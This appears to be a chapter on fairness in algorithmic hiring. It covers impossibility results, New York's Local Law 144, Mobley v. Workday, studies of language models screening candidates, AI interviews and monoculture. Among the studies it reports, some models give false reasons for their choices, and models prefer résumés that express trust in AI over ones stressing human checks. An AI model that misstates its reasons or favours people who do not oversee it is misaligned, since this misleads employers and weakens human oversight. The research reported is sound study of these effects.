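The impact ratio compares selection rates. An employer might care more about mistakes and want a tool to be equally reliable for every group. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that several reasonable versions of this aim usually cannot all be met at once. She was writing about scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, but the same arithmetic applies to any decision to pass or reject someone.

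Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. In each group, the tool rejects 20% of the qualified people, and 80% of the people it passes are qualified. In group A it passes 40 qualified applicants. Those 40 are 80% of everyone it passes, so it also passes 10 of the 50 unqualified applicants, or 20%. In group B it passes 24 qualified applicants and 6 of the 70 unqualified ones, or 8.6%.

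The general relationship is

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified. PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of passed applicants who are qualified. FNR, the *false-negative rate*, is the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects, and FPR, the *false-positive rate*, is the share of unqualified applicants it passes. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The factor containing *p* is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, FPR must differ unless the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants or the tool never passes an unqualified one.

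In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant. Unqualified applicants from group A are more than twice as likely to receive one as those from group B. An employer who objects can change how the tool treats group B, but then another measure becomes unequal between the groups. Group A's PPV stays at 80% and both its error rates stay at 20%.

| Aim for group B | Passed, out of 100 | PPV | FPR | FNR | Impact ratio |
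|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same PPV and FNR as group A | 30 | 80% | 8.6% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Same FPR and FNR as group A | 38 | 63% | 20% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Meet the four-fifths guideline | 40 | 62.5% | 21% | 17% | 0.80 |

The last row is one of several ways to reach 0.80. A tool that is equally reliable in the sense of the top row falls well short of the guideline, because its impact ratio equals the ratio of the qualified shares, 30% to 50%, or 0.60. Equal error rates produce the same selection rates as in the retailer's case, 50% and 38%, so a tool could have a ratio of 0.76 whether or not it makes mistakes about men and women at the same rates.

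Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They began with three conditions. Scores should be *calibrated*, so that among people in either group who score 0.7, 70% are qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. Call those two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to *p*, which gives

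p × x + (1−p) × y = p

*y* must equal 1 − *x* for a group with *p* at 50%, and about 0.43 × (1 − *x*) for a group with *p* at 30%. Both can be true only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which would be a perfect prediction.

### A choice between kinds of fairness

These proofs assume that someone knows who is qualified, but employers usually have only a supervisor's rating or a record of sales. Suppose half of each group could do the job well, but supervisors underrate people from group B and mark only 30% of them as good. The calculation would be the same as before. Judged by those ratings, the tool would look equally reliable for both groups, yet it would pass 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, even though the groups are equally able. Before accepting that fairness requires a trade-off, an employer should ask how much of the difference in *p* comes from the label.

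Better information can sometimes help with this. In their work on discrimination law, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose racial bias leads them to write weaker recommendation letters for some college applicants. Only an algorithm with access to applicants' race can detect that one group later gets better grades than its letters suggest, and correct for the bias. Discrimination law often discourages employers from this use of race.

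Where the difference in *p* is real, the theorems rule out meeting every condition together, but they do not rule out fair hiring. They apply equally to a recruiter reading résumés, whose error rates nobody has calculated. The conflict gets smaller as the groups become more alike. If 50% of one group and 48% of the other were qualified, the false-positive rates in the example would be 20% and 18.5%, a difference few people would object to. Kleinberg and colleagues consider it an advantage that algorithms quantify such trade-offs, because people then have to say which one they accept.

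The choice can reasonably depend on the stage. In early screening, a wrongful rejection usually does more harm than a wrongful pass, which is a good reason to equalise the false-negative rate and tolerate a lower PPV for one group. An employer would have to weigh the errors quite differently for a final decision on dismissal.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires many employers to publish their impact ratios. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that replace human judgement in hiring or promotion or substantially assist it. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, and the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also tell candidates that it uses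 such a tool.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other laws may give rejected applicants grounds to sue.

For a tool that scores candidates instead of passing or failing them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may have little to do with the employer's decision. Suppose scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only people above a score that 5% of the higher-scoring group reach, 2.9% of the other group will reach it, and the ratio of interview rates is 0.58.

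Few employers seem to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had investigators search the websites of several hundred employers in the months after enforcement began, and they found audits on very few. This does not show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially" assists human judgement, and one that decides it does not has nothing to post.

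The penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city had relied largely on complaints, which was unlikely to work well because an applicant who finds no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool scored her.

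Even with full compliance, the published ratios would omit age and disability. If iTutorGroup did reject older applicants automatically, as the EEOC alleged, its software might still have produced acceptable ratios by sex and race. Age would be simple to add, but disability is harder because many applicants do not disclose it and a single ratio would combine people who face different obstacles. For example, a timed test may be impossible for an applicant with a tremor but no trouble for one who uses a wheelchair.

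### *Mobley v. Workday*

Age and disability are at issue in a closely watched American lawsuit over screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that used Workday's tools, and all of them had rejected him. HR Dive reports that he inferred the rejections were automatic because many came immediately or in the middle of the night.

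His main legal theory is *disparate impact*, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of intent. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) sets out the steps. The plaintiff first identifies a practice that causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that discriminates less. A low impact ratio can therefore support the first step, but it does not decide the case.

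Workday first defended itself by pointing out that it was not the employer in these cases. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly handed it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a nationwide group claim for people aged 40 and over. In March 2026 she held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

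Mobley's claims include disability discrimination. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, brought a separate disability claim, which Lin dismissed in March because the complaint gave no facts about how the tools discriminated. According to HR Dive, the amended complaint alleged that the tools used interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, all commonly correlated with illness. Lin allowed this claim to proceed on 22 June.

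The June order was mostly procedural, though some reports made it sound like an endorsement of the theory. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued Hughes had no permission to add these allegations, but Lin found that the permission she had given covered them. In CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026), Maatman said that Workday had not challenged whether the allegations were sufficient. The order also allowed claims under California law by people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California.

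Workday says the claims are false. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age ...", and that its customers make the hiring decisions. This does not fully answer Hughes, who argues that software can disadvantage ill people without any record of their health. No court has decided whether the tools mark people down for gaps. If they do, and nobody at Workday had considered why people have gaps, that would be the same kind of specification failure as the six-month gap filters in *Hidden Workers*.

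*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a test for whether a fact is only a proxy for a protected trait. In Fagan's example, a bank predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, those two facts lose all their predictive power, which means they were proxies for divorce. Similarly, gaps in employment would be proxies for health if they stopped predicting performance once a model included applicants' health. Employers seldom have the data for that test, because US law restricts medical questions before a job offer. They can more easily apply Fagan's practical rule, which is to remove a proxy if the model predicts just as well without it.

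### The evidence for and against a class action

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone the tools had screened. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, reports that the plaintiffs' experts found disparities in rejection of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

Those figures measure how unlikely it is that chance produced the gaps, not how large the gaps are. If two groups of 5,000 people had selection rates of 50% and 32%, the difference would be about 18 standard deviations and the impact ratio would be 0.64. In two groups of a million, rates of 50% and 48.7% would also be about 18 standard deviations apart, but the ratio would be 0.97. Workday's customers handle an enormous number of applications, so a gap as small as the second is a serious possibility.

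The plaintiffs also cite rejections that arrived within minutes, at night or at weekends. This suggests automation, but not necessarily AI. An ordinary knockout question can trigger an instant rejection, and a recruiter's decisions may go out overnight in a batch.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings that opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It argued that the case concerns three different features, which two companies built and each customer sets up for itself. One compares a résumé's skills with a job posting, another grades how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for new jobs. For most of the 15,000, it said, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.

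Workday said that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the feature's effect. People join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their accounts would consist of rejections whether or not the software made any difference. A useful comparison would need the selection rates for all applicants at both sets of employers.

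Workday's point about age is stronger. The company said the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it had to hand over contain no ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. A company that keeps protected traits out of its system also leaves out the data needed to check for discrimination. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

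The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported Mobley in April 2024, when Workday was trying to have his amended complaint dismissed. The federal government has since turned against disparate impact, the legal theory he relies on. An executive order in 2025 directed agencies to move away from it, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law to the extent that they allow liability for unequal effects alone.

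On 16 October the EEOC sent a rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines to the White House office that reviews regulations. Those parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agency planned to issue the rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Later in October it withdrew its 2012 guidance on criminal records, in which it had warned employers that blanket exclusions could have a disparate impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance*.

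None of this repeals disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. State regulators and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still use it. Employers may even be worse off in one respect. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that they would lose an accepted way to show that a test is valid but remain liable if it is not. Some states are also adding to employers' duties. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

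The EEOC now concentrates on intentional discrimination, for which the same statistics can serve as evidence. An employer who sees an unexplained ratio of 0.54 every year and changes nothing will find it harder to claim the result was accidental. But a separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with the planned end of the agency's annual workforce report, it could remove the main federal duty to collect such data about applicants, and employers that stop collecting the data will be unable to calculate the ratio.

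## Language models as judges of candidates

Most of the systems described so far take in fields, such as a yes or no, a number of years or a count of keywords. A large language model can read the whole application. If an applicant ran a weekend market stall for four years, the model can classify this as retail experience without a rule about market stalls. It can also connect an eight-month gap with a line in the cover letter about nursing a sick father. It can therefore handle many of the doubtful cases and exceptions that a knockout filter gets wrong.

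With a language model, employers don't need rules that foresee every case, but someone still has to say what makes a good candidate. Employers usually do this in a *prompt*, the written instructions they give the model, and the model has to decide whatever the prompt leaves open.

### What a prompt leaves open

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used a short prompt to match freelancers with projects. They told the model it was an expert in such matching, gave it a freelancer's profile and a client's project description, and asked it to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and justify the rating in at most two sentences. The prompt named no criteria, so the weight given to each factor came from what the model had learned in training.

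The prompt also asks for a "probability of hiring", which predicts what clients will do rather than how well the freelancer will work. This target therefore has the same weakness as a model trained to imitate recruiters. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the model might even allow for the chance that the freelancer turns the project down.

Some prompts specify even less. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The models received the firm, job title, location and date of each vacancy, but no list of duties. They had to supply the requirements and the pass mark as well as the weights.

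A passing rating from a language model may be of little use, because the model may pass everyone. Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, had nine models play an HR manager and judge completed personality questionnaires. No model rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two gave every candidate the top rating. The test used one questionnaire and very few candidates, so it is only a reason for employers to check how many candidates a model would pass with their prompt.

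An employer can write a more detailed scoring guide, for example one that gives customer-service experience twice the weight of qualifications. The guide is then a weighted scorecard that the model fills in. Unless the guide also defines good customer-service experience, the employer still leaves that judgment to the model.

### Recovering the unstated weights

Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a European freelance marketplace, wanted to find out how much weight a model gave to each attribute of a freelancer, such as skills, experience and daily rate. They used a *full factorial design*, a method borrowed from economists who study recruiters. They chose a few values for each attribute and generated a profile for every possible combination. Because each attribute varied independently of the others, the average difference in score between profiles with different values of an attribute showed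 that attribute's effect.

The researchers paired each of the resulting 10,800 profiles of software developers with each of 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 pairs three times. The researchers then estimated how many points a freelancer lost, on average, for each departure from an ideal candidate.

| Departure from the ideal | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client wanted | −2.25 |
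| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Closely related technical skills | −0.3 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's budget | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | About 0 |

The sum of these fixed penalties and a few smaller effects accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Although the model read text and wrote explanations, it behaved much like a scorecard with weights that nobody at the company had chosen. Suppose one freelancer has exactly the right skills but only a year's experience. Another has enough experience but the wrong skills, wants to work from home on an on-site project, and charges well over the budget. The first loses 2.25 points and the second at most 1.8, so the model ranks the second higher. Some clients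 would agree with this ranking, but many would not.

The penalty for a low daily rate is harder to defend. One of the model's explanations was that a rate below the offer might indicate limited experience, but the profile already stated the freelancer's experience. A client who hoped to save money would have had no reason to expect cheaper freelancers to score lower.

The comparison with a scorecard is limited because the profiles differed only in a fixed set of fields. They contained no unusual details, such as a market stall or a sick father, for the model to interpret. The experiment shows how the model handles ordinary trade-offs, but not whether it can interpret such details flexibly, which is supposed to be a language model's advantage.

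The weights also changed with the task. When the model ranked three profiles together instead of scoring each one separately, skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation counted for much less, and names and education counted for more. In a second test, with copywriters instead of developers, female names lowered the score on average. An employer who checked the weights for one job and one type of question would therefore know little about the weights for other jobs and questions.

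Language models give some unstated weight to things that few employers would think to test. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 566 real résumés and had a language model rewrite the opening paragraph of each in several ways, without changing the qualifications. One version expressed trust in AI, another more cautiously stressed checking AI's output and keeping people in charge of decisions, and a third did not mention AI.

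All seven models tested preferred the trusting version to the cautious one, by 42 to 81 percentage points. They also preferred the version that did not mention AI to the cautious one, by 6 to 62 points. Mao and colleagues found that this effect was small compared with that of real differences in qualifications, so it would matter most between similar candidates. But a habit of checking the software's output is probably a strength in an accountant, for example, and an employer using one of these models would unknowingly select against it.

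### Choosing between a better and a worse candidate

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from pairs of candidates in which one has everything the other has and more. People should agree on the stronger candidate in such pairs, even if they reasonably disagree about how to weigh different strengths in other cases.

They collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to write a résumé that exactly met a job's stated requirements. They then made a worse version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a better one by adding one to three that the employer preferred. The model under test could pick either candidate or say that neither was better. The table shows the share of pairs in which it picked the better candidate, given as ranges because two models wrote the résumés.

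| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Share of errors in which it declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% |

When candidates differed by only one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better one less than half the time, and less often than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But if errors divided the same way at every level of difficulty, the last column implies that the larger model chose the worse candidate in only about 3% of these hardest pairs, compared with 23% for the smaller one, and that its other errors were failures to choose. If an employer settled those ties with a coin toss, both models would end up right about 70% of the time. If a recruiter reviewed the ties instead, the larger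 model would be much more useful, because it rarely chose the worse candidate. Software that forces a model to rank everyone removes this advantage.

Castleman and colleagues also tested models on pairs of equally qualified candidates whose résumés differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The right answer was that neither candidate was better. GPT-5 gave that answer for 98% of software engineer pairs but only 84% of nurse pairs. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, gave it for 37% of software engineer pairs and picked one candidate in the rest. Some models justified such choices with false reasons, such as better formatting when the two résumés were formatted similarly.

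Larger and newer models generally did better, and the best ones tested date from 2025, so employers can probably buy better models now. But the researchers wrote most of the résumés with AI, and when they used real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points.

Even a perfect result would not show how a model weighs qualifications against each other, because none of these pairs requires it to trade one for another. The test also takes the job advertisement as the standard, so if an advertisement asks for a degree that the work does not need, a model gets full marks for preferring the graduate.

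### Effects of race, gender and disability

When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models tended to choose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied such effects on a much larger scale, testing 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from public data on the work and made eight versions of each résumé, one for each combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times.

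Twenty of the models were finished products of the kind that employers use. Wang and colleagues pooled these models' choices and adjusted for differences in qualifications. They found that the models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. These percentages compare the two candidates in a pair, so in 100 pairs of a woman and an identical man, the models would choose the woman about 53 times. They would choose a Black candidate over a White one about 52 times, and a disabled candidate over one without a disability about 48 times. The researchers calculate that being a woman raised a candidate's chances roughly as much as an extra year of education.

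No employer had asked for these advantages and penalties. Wang and colleagues trace much of them to *post-training*, the stage at which a developer takes a model that can only continue a text and trains it further to follow instructions and conform to human norms. They compared ten pairs of models with the same design, one from before this stage and one from after it. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

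Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because models hardly respond to anything in a résumé before post-training. Post-training made the penalty for disability about 2.5 times as large, but it made the weight on every qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, so disability counted for less relative to qualifications than before. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew to about five times their former size, slightly more than the weights on qualifications. However, employers use the post-trained model, which rejects disabled applicants more often than the model did before post-training.

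Wang and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a family of models, for the cause of the difference. Among the safety training examples, those containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. That fits the results, but it comes from one family of models, and nobody has shown that adding more such examples would remove the penalty.

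Human employers do worse by most of these measures. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, researchers sent out fictitious applications. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more than men. The comparison is rough because the human studies took place in several countries and counted replies from employers, while the models made forced choices between two people. Wang and colleagues also stated each candidate's race, gender and disability in a separate block of the résumé. Few real résumés do this, and a model may treat an explicit label differently from a hint. A model that favours Black candidates when it reads the word "Black" could still mark down something else that is more common on their résumés. Similarly, the disability claim in *Mobley v. Workday*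 concerns gaps in employment, not a declared disability.

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, one common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved profiles with White names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a large experiment with American employers. Of the thirteen models released later, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no statistically significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women.

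Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence for the later generation is good, but the earlier one consists only of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the older bias may have been specific to that model. The later preference does not seem to be permanent, since GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear difference by race or gender.

The average gap also understates how often a name changed the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the gap of 3.01 points, gave the two otherwise identical candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. In roughly 2,180 of these, only the candidate with the Black name got a yes, and in 1,460 only the candidate with the White name did. The impact ratio would reflect only the difference between those two numbers, so it would miss most of the people whom a name hurt or helped.

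An employer that replaces one model with another changes the specification even if the prompt stays the same. A firm that moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini would have gone from a preference for White names to a smaller preference for Black names. It may not want either preference, and it would not notice them unless it repeated its tests after each update.

### Same competence, different presentation

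Irrelevant details other than names can also affect a score. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's résumé. One used bullet points, one was wordier, one was arranged in paragraphs, one was polished in the style of an AI, and one was slightly jumbled, as text often is after software extracts it from a file. An automatic check removed any version that added or lost a relevant fact.

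Chen and Xiao had six small, freely available models score each résumé separately, then compared the scores of candidates for the same job. Changing both candidates' résumés from bullet points to another format altered the outcome in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs, but changing the format still altered the outcome in 29.6% of its comparisons.

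Some of these changes corrected a comparison that the model had first got wrong. About a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates of the same standard, where a change does less harm, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead also counted as a change. The models were much smaller than those an employer would probably buy from a leading company. Still, the instability is too great to dismiss. The results of simple keyword matching changed in only 4% to 5% of comparisons, though partly because the test kept most of the keywords in place.

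This fault is poor measurement, not a wrong objective, like the personality scores that changed with the file format. A better prompt may help a little. When Chen and Xiao put the same request into the conversation format that Llama 3.1 8B was trained on, its accuracy rose from 62% to 78%, but changes in presentation still altered more than a quarter of its results.

A cover letter's style may depend on which AI tool wrote it. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write letters for the same candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When the scoring models had only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average, and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 0.53 below. The two models whose letters were at a consistent disadvantage are both small and free to run on a personal computer. Some of the scoring models also favoured their own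 letters. When the scoring models had the candidate's CV as well, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points, which suggests that an employer should not have a model judge a letter without the CV.

The researchers then estimated how this could affect a shortlist. For each job, they ranked 50 candidates by CV, then assigned letters from one writer to the top 25 and letters from another to the bottom 25. In the worst combination, the choice of writer pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. This case is extreme because all the strong candidates would have to use the weakest tool and all the others one of the best. Ordinary inconsistency had already displaced about two of the 25 when everyone used the same writer.

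Similarity to the job advertisement counted most in a letter's favour with the nine models, nearly three times as much as readability, the next feature. A language model can detect similar meaning as well as exact words, but an applicant can still pad her letter to match the advertisement, as she would for a keyword filter.

### Interviews led by AI

The best evidence for using AI in hiring comes from a field experiment in which the AI interviewed applicants but did not judge their answers. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) identifies the company as PSG Global Solutions and the interviewer as Anna AI, the company's own voice agent (software that holds a spoken conversation).

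The company received 70,884 applications for 48 vacancies. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, the main comparison covers 53,660 applications that the researchers randomly assigned to an AI or a human interviewer. They let another group of applicants choose between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview together with a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

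Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which reproduces an earlier summary of the study, adds that they were 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be working there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Because applicants were assigned at random and the outcomes were real jobs, this is much stronger evidence than any test on invented résumés.

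The retention figure counts all applicants, not only those who started work. If 18% more people start and 17% more are there a month later, new employees stay at about the same rate as before. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of those hired, so the AI interviews allowed recruiters to hire more people without a loss of quality. That suggests recruiters had previously been turning away applicants who could do the work.

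The likely explanation is consistency, which is also the advantage of structured interviews generally. In the transcripts, the AI's interviews were more consistent than people's but still responded to what each applicant said, and they also contained more information relevant to the decision. A human interviewer who is tired or in a hurry may forget to ask about difficult customers, and the recruiter who reads the notes cannot tell whether the applicant had nothing to say or was never asked.

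eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the results. The experiment covered one kind of job in one country, and a month is a short time to judge an employee. The main limit on what an employer can conclude is that people made the hiring decisions, so the experiment did not test having the same software score the interviews and reject applicants.

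### When many employers share a model

An employer can test its own model and still miss a harm that arises only when other employers use it too. Researchers call this situation *algorithmic monoculture*. Suppose five employers each use a screen that wrongly rejects 20% of capable applicants, and a capable person applies to all five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is

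0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

If the five screens are identical, the chance is 20%. Each employer would measure the same error rate in both cases and see nothing wrong.

Capable applicants pass an average of four screens out of five whether the screens are independent or identical. With independent screens, nearly all of them pass at least one, while with identical screens 80% pass all five and 20% pass none. Bommasani and Bana found signs of this second pattern in real applications screened by a single vendor.

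Kleinberg and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can lose as well. Suppose two shops hire in turn from the same applicants, and a score underrates the best applicant. If both shops use the score, both overlook her, but if the second makes its own assessment, it has a fair chance of finding her, even if its assessments are somewhat less accurate on average. A score that would improve either shop's decisions in isolation can therefore leave the two with worse staff overall when both use it.

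Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, as Kim, Garg and colleagues note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Employers have a certain number of jobs to fill, so about as many people find work either way. Applicants the shared model favours receive several offers and can pick the job that suits them best. But this gain goes to people who would have found work anyway, and someone whom every employer rejects because of the same error gets nothing from it.

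Buying from different companies helps only if their models make different mistakes. In Pagan and colleagues' study, nine models from several developers ranked candidates very similarly, with an average rank correlation of over 0.9. Much of that agreement may be correct. But the models also tended to agree on which AI had written the best letter for a given candidate, which has nothing to do with the candidate's ability. That correlation was 0.63 when the models were given only the letter and 0.27 when they were also given the CV. These figures cover only one kind of irrelevant preference, and errors about qualifications may overlap more or less.

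Even a moderate overlap can undo most of the protection that comes from applying to several employers. Suppose that in 30% of cases all five screens reach the same verdict, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two screens is then 0.3, and the chance that all five reject a capable applicant is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.03% ≈ 6%

That is nearly 200 times the figure for independent screens. Other patterns of overlap with the same correlation would give a lower figure, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

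The applicants whom every employer rejects may not be a random sample. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion across the whole job market. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern. Discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, so an applicant can find work at the others and a regulator can pursue the worst offenders one at a time. Neither is possible if every company's model has the same preference. In their data, the clearest shared preference is for women, whom all twenty finished models favoured. The effect of disability differed between models, and some favoured disabled candidates. A disabled applicant marked down by one model might therefore do better with an employer that uses another.

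## Human review of automated decisions

An applicant rejected by every employer's model could still get a job if a person at one of those employers read her application and disagreed. Many employers and legislators rely on this kind of check. The reviewer can notice something the specification omits and *override* the system by departing from its score or recommendation.

### Individual justice

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) sets out the philosophical case for review. People who want human judgement in automated decisions often appeal to what Binns calls *individual justice*, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea, because rules and trained models both work by generalising.

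Suppose a retailer's model marks down an applicant because she left three jobs in two years, and a reviewer learns that all three shops closed. Nobody wrote a rule about closures, and the training records may contain no one with the same history. The reviewer can still see that the closures explain the short stays, so they should not count against her.

The same discretion lets a reviewer approve someone because she likes them. It also makes results less consistent, because another reviewer might never ask why the jobs ended. Schauer defended rules partly because they take such decisions away from individuals. Whether discretion does more good than harm depends on how often reviewers use it well, and researchers have some evidence on that.

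### Recruiters who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had adopted the same online test for a low-skilled service job. The paper does not name the job, but compares it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred.

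Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer than those hired without it, or about 14% longer on a simpler measure that counted only people who had already left. The researchers could compare the two groups because firms introduced the test at different sites at different times. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the typical worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training.

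To work out what overrides reveal, Hoffman and colleagues describe a recruiter who values each applicant at

U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here *a* is the applicant's worth to the firm, which the recruiter can judge only roughly. The term *b* is anything else that attracts the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression of talent, and *k* is how much weight it gets. Recruiters with good private information and recruiters with a high *k* both overrule the test often, so distinguishing them requires comparing the quality of their hires, not the number of overrides. If *k* were zero for everyone, recruiters would overrule the test only when they knew better, and those who did it more would make better hires.

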